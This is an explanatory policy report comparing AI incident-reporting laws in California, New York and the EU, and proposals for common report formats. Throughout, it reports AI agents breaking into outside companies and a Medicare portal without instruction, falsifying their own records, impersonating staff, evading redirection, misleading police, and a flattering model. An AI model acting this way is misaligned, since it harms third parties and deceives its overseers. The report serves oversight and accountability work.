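No law seems to have required Google to tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to officials, who mostly keep the reports confidential. Developers covered by these laws can no longer choose whether and when to report the worst incidents to officials, but they still decide nearly everything about what the public learns.

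### The three regimes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It states that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. New York's RAISE Act, amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

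The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce those rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the details of incident reporting. Developers can sign the Code or show that they comply with the Act in another way.

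| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and serious cyber breaches |
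| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| What the public sees | At most an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | At most an anonymised annual summary, from 2028 | No incident reports |

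In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California and New York can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that an earlier version of New York's law set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

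### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
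4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

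Only the fourth kind of incident can cover an event that harmed nobody. The laws' definition of the second kind is unclear. The harm itself may have to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion, or a smaller harm may be enough if the risk was that large.

New York's lawmakers originally chose a broader definition. According to the National Law Review's summary, the earlier version included critical failures of technical or administrative controls and unauthorised use of a model. Most of the 2026 failures in developers' own systems involved a failed control of some kind, so developers would have found it harder to argue that the law did not cover those failures.

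The EU's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report if its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The developer must report even if the model led to the harm only indirectly, or if the developer only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did.

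The Code also requires much more information than California's law. A California report must include a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer following the Code must describe the victims, the chain of events and its response, and later add a root cause analysis that covers the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that. Apart from names and technical traces, these requirements cover most of what critics wanted from Anthropic's espionage report.

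Developers that follow the Code must also look for incidents, including in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers. This makes it harder for a company to avoid bad news by not looking for it. But the Code requires developers to report near misses only as supporting data in a report about a serious incident.

### Three events tested against the definitions

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update came before any of these rules applied, and the espionage campaign by the group GTG-1002 came before SB 53 took effect. The table treats all three regimes as if they had been in force at the time of each incident. California and New York share a definition, so the table gives the same answers for both states.

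| Event | Report due in California and New York? | Report due in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Almost certainly not | Only if OpenAI knew or had good reason to suspect serious harm to someone's health |
| GTG-1002's use of Claude, September 2025 | No, on the published facts | Probably, within five days |
| OpenAI agent's entry into a Medicare portal, June 2026 | Probably not | Perhaps, within five days |

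Flattery isn't one of the three kinds of conduct in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. If a user had died, a lawyer might argue that OpenAI had lost control of the model, since neither state defines "loss of control". That argument would be weak, because the model was doing what its training had rewarded. The states' laws also cover only models above the computing threshold, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much computing GPT-4o took.

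The EU's Code fits this case better because it explicitly includes mental health. If ChatGPT encouraged a user to stop taking medication and the user then became seriously ill, that could count as a serious incident. But OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for psychological distress at the time. The Code would have required it to watch the press and social media for such cases, though OpenAI might still have disputed that the update led to any particular person's illness.

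In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic reported successful intrusions but no deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. People had also approved the main steps, so the attack probably had meaningful human oversight. Under EU rules, a handful of successful intrusions by a suspected state group seems to qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic would then have had to send officials an initial report within five days of learning that Claude was involved. It published its own report about two months after the attacks, and whether it also filed one with EU officials isn't public.

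The Medicare case comes closer to the states' definition, because an agent entered a government system without anyone telling it to. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and there is no sign that this incident caused either. OpenAI would have had to report the access only if the agent had also deceived the company in a way that increased catastrophic risk, and the public doesn't know enough about the agent's behaviour to judge whether it did.

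The EU's text leaves two questions open in the Medicare case. The first, which also affects GTG-1002, is whether unauthorised access alone counts as a serious incident. A developer could argue that it doesn't, because the AI Act's definition covers harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment but doesn't list cyber breaches separately. That definition prevails over the Code if they conflict. The second question is whether harm outside the EU counts, which the Code doesn't specify. The Code does cover a model's entire lifecycle, so OpenAI couldn't easily avoid reporting the access just because it happened during training.

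### What has happened since SB 53 took effect?

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page tells developers how to file reports confidentially. No filing has become public, as expected, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act. Lawmakers justified the exemption by saying the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise incident response.

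The first official summary isn't due until 2027, and it may contain little. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. If the summary lists no incidents for 2026, that won't mean that none occurred.

Snow's answer is reasonable for the parts of the definition that require death, injury or enormous damage, but the part about deception is less clear. METR and Redwood found that some of the agents had falsified entries in their own records, but they published this 16 days after the hearing. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, probably not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. If it doesn't, the deception would meet the definition only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't explain how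 to measure that.

The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. If it decides the incident doesn't, it files nothing, and officials have to rely on other sources. In this case, they could use the accounts that Hugging Face and OpenAI had published.

OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request for mandatory monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, but the quoted request doesn't mention telling the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover the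 OpenAI hack (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

Wiener also joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). His own law had taken effect less than a year earlier.

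No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known either. The best-known complaint concerns a safety plan rather than an unreported incident. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than choose their own plan, follow it and describe it honestly. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

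New York has already copied California's definition, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect how other governments regulate AI.

### Will confidential reports replace public ones?

A company that has filed a confidential report may feel it has done its duty. It can tell reporters it has informed the authorities, and its lawyers can point out that a public account would only help plaintiffs. Google did something similar with Gemini, telling authorities but not the public, though nobody has said a reporting law prompted this. A high legal threshold could also discourage companies from publishing accounts of lesser incidents, because they can truthfully say the law didn't require a report.

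Confidential reporting could also lead companies to publish more. Once staff have reconstructed the timeline and found the cause for officials, a public version takes much less work. In Verrecchia's model, a company hides the worst 20% of its news when disclosure costs 0.1. If preparing the official report halved that cost, the company would hide only the worst 10%. But staff time is probably a smaller part of the cost than legal risk and the value of the details to competitors, which confidential filing doesn't reduce much.

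Filing may slightly reduce the legal risk in Europe. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also affect voluntary accounts, because they ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. The ban covers statements outside official filings, so it could apply to a postmortem on a company's website, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Companies might respond by checking their postmortems more carefully or by making them vaguer.

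Outsiders can report incidents too. Hugging Face could send Cal OES its own report of a break-in, for example, but officials only have to review developers' reports. SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety risks if they take certain concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company. It doesn't protect them for going to journalists, who first disclosed several of the failures of 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

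So far there is no good evidence for either effect. Most of the failures that companies disclosed in 2026 probably fell below California's reporting threshold, so the companies had no California filing that could replace a public account.

### Two proposals that would tell officials more

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require large developers to send officials summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a standard for these reports that would also suit the EU's Code.

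Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals it. For each, the developer would give evidence about means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of a model's motives, for example, would include logs of misbehaviour staff had observed. The developer would send the part about employees to regulators confidentially, because it might show a malicious insider what to avoid. The part about misbehaving models would be more suitable for a public summary.

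The standard covers periodic reports and isn't meant to replace incident reports, but it could still reveal warnings earlier. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a forbidden message board in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a log of observed misbehaviour should have included that. Officials might not have understood its importance, since OpenAI's own responders let a later test continue.

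Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different definition of an incident. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim that the model can't help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened one of the claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could examine the model to find the cause, then require all relevant developers to improve their security.

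Ortega borrows these powers from American regulators of nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. His definition doesn't depend on how many people were hurt, so it can include near misses. GTG-1002 would probably have qualified if Anthropic had claimed that its safeguards would stop such attacks. The GPT-4o update probably wouldn't have, since it had little to do with national security. The Medicare access would fall outside the proposal if the model had not yet been released, though Ortega says developers could in principle write such cases before release.

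The weakness is that the developer would write the claims. A company that promised only that its model couldn't design a nuclear weapon would have very few incidents to report, so the agency would need the power to reject a case that claimed too little.

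## Could voluntary accounts converge on a common format?

California and the EU specify what a confidential incident report must contain, but nobody has set similar rules for the accounts AI developers publish voluntarily. Parts of a common format already exist, including shared names for attackers' methods and an incident form with 29 fields. Developers would still have to agree to use them and to write more than the minimum.

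### The pieces that exist

| Piece | What it standardises | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Names for attackers' techniques | An explanation of a fault that involves no attacker |
| ATLAS | Names for attacks on AI systems | The same |
| STIX | A computer-readable format for technical traces | The traces, if a company keeps them back |
| OECD reporting framework | The fields of an incident form | A reason to fill it in |
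| AI Incident Database | Labels for publicly known cases | Cases nobody has made public |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | What member companies may tell one another, and how they may use it | Information for the public |

Anthropic classified the activity of 832 banned accounts using ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. Security teams in many industries use its names for those techniques. Guru and colleagues worked with Verizon to include some of their results in the company's 2026 report on data breaches, so those results reached defenders who may never read an AI developer's blog.

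MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems themselves. Its September 2025 release listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies and began grading the evidence for each technique, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A grade of "feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting. MITRE (2026) later used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and to find the steps that attackers depend on most.

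ATT&CK covers a criminal's use of Claude to write malicious software, and ATLAS covers the hijacking of an AI agent. Neither covers GPT-4o's flattery, because nobody attacked anything. The Hugging Face break-in fits only partly, because ATT&CK has names for using stolen credentials but none for an agent's decision to attack a company outside its task.

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for exchanging indicators of compromise. A STIX file can link a server's address to a malicious program, the program to a hacking group, and the group to the names that other companies use for it. Security software can read the file directly. The sender can also mark how widely recipients may share each entry.

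The AI Incident Database relies on information that is already public. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that people review each case before it enters the database and then label it using two schemes, one with 70 criteria and one with 18. Labelling can't supply facts that aren't public. Gemini's break-ins, for example, could hardly have appeared in the database before the Wall Street Journal reported them.

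The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed on terms for exchanging information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) among the things members have shared. It also mentions plans to bring in other AI companies. OpenAI's agents might count under "model autonomy", one of the worrying capabilities the agreement covers, but a reward signal that made ChatGPT too flattering doesn't fit well anywhere in it.

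### The OECD's form

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its form in March 2025. Perset and her colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 that they considered essential. Anyone can submit a report, including users and victims. The form also covers *hazards*, events that could plausibly have led to harm, so it includes near misses.

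Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The optional fields include the date, the name of the AI system, its developer, the amount of harm and the action taken.

The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit reports to its AI Incidents Monitor, which until then had collected cases from the news. The OECD's *AI Incidents*, a page about this work, still describes consistent reporting around the world as a goal the organisation is working towards.

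### Three accounts on one form

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't write the accounts below for the OECD, so an empty field doesn't mean they broke a rule. The exercise only tests how much of a standard record a reader could complete from what they published.

| Mandatory field | OpenAI on GPT-4o | Anthropic on GTG-1002 | OpenAI on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Filled | Filled | Filled |
| Description | Filled | Filled for the method, vague on the results | Filled |
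| How the AI was involved | Filled: direct cause | Filled: intentional misuse | Filled: direct cause, plus human error in setting up the tests |
| Who is reporting | Filled: the developer | Filled: the developer | Filled: the developer |
| Supporting material | Nearly empty: no scores or sample answers | Nearly empty: no indicators or prompts | Partly filled: much technical detail, but no prompt |
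| Severity | Vague: possible harm only | Vague: "a handful" of intrusions | Clear enough from the damage listed |
| Type of harm | Vague: psychological, as a risk | Vague: stolen data, unnamed victims | Filled: stolen data and credentials |

All three accounts fill the fields that a company can complete by describing events in its own words. They are weakest on supporting material, which would let outsiders check those descriptions.

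The severity field is hard to fill in for the GPT-4o update. Under the OECD's definitions, the update was a hazard if it could have injured someone's health and an incident if it did. OpenAI wasn't collecting the data that would show which it was, so a truthful employee might have had to choose "hazard" only because nobody had looked for injuries.

In the field about the AI's involvement, Perset and colleagues also put overreliance and intentional misuse in one category. A person who stopped taking medication because ChatGPT approved would fall in the same category as a spy who used Claude to steal from a ministry. The form has space to explain the difference, but a count of reports in each category would not show it.

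Some of the optional fields are no easier. For Hugging Face, the "date of first known occurrence" could be any of these:

- 8 May, when an agent first tried to break into the internal service that later became the agents' way onto the internet
- 13 May, when an agent looked for a file using someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential
- 11 July, when the break-in at Hugging Face began

OpenAI puts the May events under activity "prior to" the incident. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks the company missed its warnings would say the incident began earlier. Whoever fills in the form has to decide when an incident begins, and that decision can change how negligent the company looks. OpenAI made a similar choice when it limited its GPT-4o postmortem to one update and left out the previous version, which flattered users.

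A single date is often not enough. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the incident in late September and the police heard about it in early October. The OECD's date field would record only the July date. Readers would need all three dates to tell whether Anthropic was slow to detect the incident or slow to report it.

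The form also has a field for the AI system's "maximum autonomy level", which allows one choice on a scale from "human support" to "human-out-of-the-loop". The people behind GTG-1002 approved the main steps, which suggests a human in the loop and so low autonomy. But Anthropic said Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently, which suggests high autonomy. Either answer would be defensible, so a database of them wouldn't be very informative.

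### One form or two?

A single form can record what happened, when, which model was involved, what harm followed and what the company did about it. The remaining fields need to differ between misuse and failures of the company's own systems. For misuse, readers want to know who the attackers were, how sure the company is, what techniques they used, and which technical traces others can search for. For system failures, readers want to know what changed in training or testing, who noticed the problem, why the checks failed, and whether the fix worked.

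The OECD's form has a checkbox for incidents linked to the AI model, followed by a short answer field with a character limit. OpenAI could hardly have explained in that space how several reward signals combined to make its model flatter users. Perset and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggest that policymakers may want to give people with privileged access extra guidelines on reporting causes and remedies. A short common form with one attachment for misuse and another for failures would probably work better than a longer form covering both.

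US agencies have begun defining types of AI incident themselves. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. If an attacker directed the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, the event isn't primarily a control incident.

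Of the three accounts in the table, only the one about Hugging Face fits that definition, because the agents that broke in acted without instructions. GTG-1002's operators told Claude what to do, and GPT-4o flattered people but didn't escape anyone's control. The definition is useful for the problem the agencies were addressing, but a common format built around it would leave out most of what threat reports cover and some of what postmortems cover.

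MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is also considering dividing its general guidance on incidents into one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. GTG-1002 could plausibly go in either part, whereas the OECD would record it on the same form as every other incident.

### How alike are the accounts now?

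OpenAI and Anthropic already write about misuse in fairly similar ways. Both cover one actor at a time, describe what the model did, and judge the effect. Both use the Breakout Scale for propaganda. In September 2026, Anthropic's lists of indicators also brought its reports closer to those of security firms.

Each company still uses its own labels for groups. STIX has a place for alternative names, but the companies would have to agree that two labels mean the same group, which may be difficult when each sees only part of the group's activity.

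The scales don't match either. Anthropic scored GTG-1002 at 100 out of 100 on its own measure of cyber risk. Nobody has published a way to convert that score to one of the OECD's grades, which run from "hazard" to "disaster", and the Breakout Scale doesn't apply to hacking. The companies have no common scale for failures of their own systems.

Developers also disagree about when to publish. After the mistake at Irregular, Anthropic reported its break-ins within a week of finding them, while Google decided that similar ones didn't require public disclosure. A common format wouldn't have changed Google's decision, because it would apply only once a company had decided to publish.

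Without agreed rules, outsiders can't count the failures of 2026 consistently. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security firm, refers to roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. The author's own tally, from developers' reports and "documented instances", is over 80. The difference may come partly from how incidents are counted, since an agent that submits 20 incomplete visa applications could add either one or 20 to the total.

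Participants at a NIST workshop in May evidently saw the same need. Their recommendations included common formats for reporting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### What happened to a similar standard

Developers' system cards offer a precedent for a common format. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report their tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies.

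Reed, who had helped write the standard, and two colleagues then applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), they found that each report had useful details the others lacked. All three were weaker on examples of test material and on the exact conditions under which the developers had questioned the model.

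The three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether developers have adopted the standard. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of later system cards with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (March 2025) had already addressed one of these gaps, recommending that developers publish one example question from each test, with dangerous details such as the name of a virus removed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the forum, yet all three reports were still weak on examples of test material. The advice may have come too late to change them, but the weakness suggests that developers can agree on a recommendation without following it promptly or fully.

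Incident reports would be harder to standardise than weapons test results. Developers run similar tests on each major model and publish the results in the same kind of document, so a reader with a checklist can see what is missing. If a company never reports an incident, the reader has no document to check.

### A proposal for a joint body

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an organisation that would collect incident reports from AI companies and their customers. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish advice on preventing them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange modelled partly on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports of incidents, hazards and near misses.

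Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out the draft timetable. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive adds that they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure.

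The draft would also require members to report an incident even if the AI had believed it was in a simulation, an excuse that became familiar last summer. Claude believed this when it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

The timetable would have made a difference in past cases. Google learned of Gemini's break-ins at the end of July, so a public report would have been due around the end of August, about three weeks before the newspaper story. OpenAI would have had to publish an update on its GPT-4o repairs by about late July 2025, and readers could then have asked whether it had built the promised sycophancy test. Anthropic took about two months to publish its report on GTG-1002, so it would have missed the 30-day target unless it could show that an investigation required the delay.

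But "when appropriate" is a large exception, and Google would presumably have used it. The Linux Foundation names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat as contributors. It says that other members of the alliance contributed too, but it doesn't name Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. A reporting group without those four would miss most of the incidents that prompted it.

The US government is working on its own reporting channel. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for telling federal officials. The October practices also encourage developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency.

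### Why companies might cooperate

A common format would make each report more useful to other people. Hoefer points out that a body of reports could show which controls keep failing, give testers real behaviour to test for, and help insurers judge which precautions reduce risk. Developers could also learn from one another's mistakes, as when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records.

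Companies may also publish more readily when someone else has the same facts. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which Trajectory Labs, a small testing firm, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that didn't exist, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they found their way back to the original.

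Trajectory and Epoch published separate accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers should get consent beforehand, monitor the test, and report fully afterwards. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish. He compares this to shipping, where insurers paid for inspections of ships long before governments regulated them.

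It is a good example, but the circumstances were favourable. Neither organisation sells a leading AI model, and Neely concedes that both had reputational reasons to be open. The companies that Gemini broke into published nothing that forced Google to respond.

### Why they might not

A company that stays silent usually faces no penalty, while a candid report can help plaintiffs, as Hoefer notes. A standard form could discourage candor further by putting the most damaging facts in the same place in every report.

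In the National Law Review article, the lawyer Frances Green suggests that companies should, where appropriate, have lawyers direct incident investigations and the resulting reports so that both can be kept confidential in court. She also expects the October definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A developer that writes "control incident" on a voluntary form may therefore have conceded something it would rather dispute later.

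Competition is a smaller obstacle to sharing some fields of a report than others. A competitor learns little from the date of an incident but could learn a good deal from a full account of how a model was trained. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear competitive harm, penalties or liability. It wants precise, fairly narrow rules for mandatory reports and thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses.

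Unlike the forum, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends making companies report near misses. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of serious cases and trying out a *safe harbour*, a promise of some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The forum reasonably worries that trivial reports could overwhelm officials. But its members would be the ones reporting, and Google's silence about Gemini suggests that some of them wouldn't volunteer much to the public. A safe harbour would address the forum's worry about liability more directly than a narrow definition would.

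Even a company that uses the form can say very little. Suppose a developer reported a break-in like Gemini's on the OECD's form as follows:

| Field | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Title | AI model reached outside systems during a test |
| Description | A wrong setting gave a model access to third-party systems. We have corrected it. |
| How the AI was involved | Human error |
| Who is reporting | An employee of the developer |
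| Supporting material | A link to the company's safety policy |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Other: none identified |

Every mandatory field has an answer, but a reader doesn't learn the month, which model was involved, how many companies it entered, or that it guessed a password. Perset and colleagues allow organisations that adopt the framework to make more fields mandatory, and those organisations should do so for developers. Otherwise a company could cite a completed international form as proof of its openness while omitting these details.

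Companies could also agree on every field in a form and still disagree about how the rest of the reporting system should work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven decisions designers have to make, including who receives reports, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards.

### A short public record and a fuller private one

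SAFE's timetable points towards a compromise, in which a company publishes a brief record of each incident and gives the sensitive details to a body that can use them. The division might look like this:

| Subject | Public record | Confidential record |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When it began, when the company found out, when it told those affected | Full timeline, including internal warnings |
| Model | Name and version, or "unreleased" | Relevant details of training and testing |
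| Scale | Number of confirmed victims and how the company counted them | Victims' names |
| Cause | A paragraph in plain language | Prompts, logs and test results |
| Technical traces | The list, once publishing it is safe | The list, immediately |
| Repairs | What will change and by when | Evidence that the repairs work |
| Omissions | What is missing, why, and when the company will reconsider | The facts behind each reason |

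For GTG-1002, Anthropic would have given the server addresses to the confidential body at once and set a date to reconsider releasing them. Without revealing the addresses, the body could then have confirmed publicly that they existed and matched real attacks, which would have answered much of the criticism.

The row on omissions would probably help most, because readers often can't tell whether a company left something out to protect a victim, to avoid a lawsuit or because it never had the information. A company might give a false reason, but readers could question it, and someone with access to the confidential record could check it.

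The public record should also be easy to produce early. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports are unreliable when companies have to explain the root cause on a short deadline. A company could first publish the dates, the model and the known harm, then add the cause once it has found one, much as OpenAI did with its two posts on GPT-4o.

Companies might move anything embarrassing into the confidential record. To prevent this, the receiving body would need the power to object, and members would have to agree in advance which facts are always public. A voluntary body could expel a company that broke the rules, but expulsion might not worry a company that was reluctant to join. Expulsion would be a stronger deterrent if customers or insurers insisted on membership.

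GovAI says OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, so a confidential record of that case exists in some form. Readers can't tell what it contains or whether it matches the 37 pages OpenAI published.

Some incidents would have no developer to report them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself between devices. This one could also adapt its strategy as it spread. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this work in arguing for independent reporting that reaches beyond the largest companies. A victim or researcher would often have to fill in the form for such an incident. The OECD's form already allows for that, but an outsider often couldn't say which model was involved.
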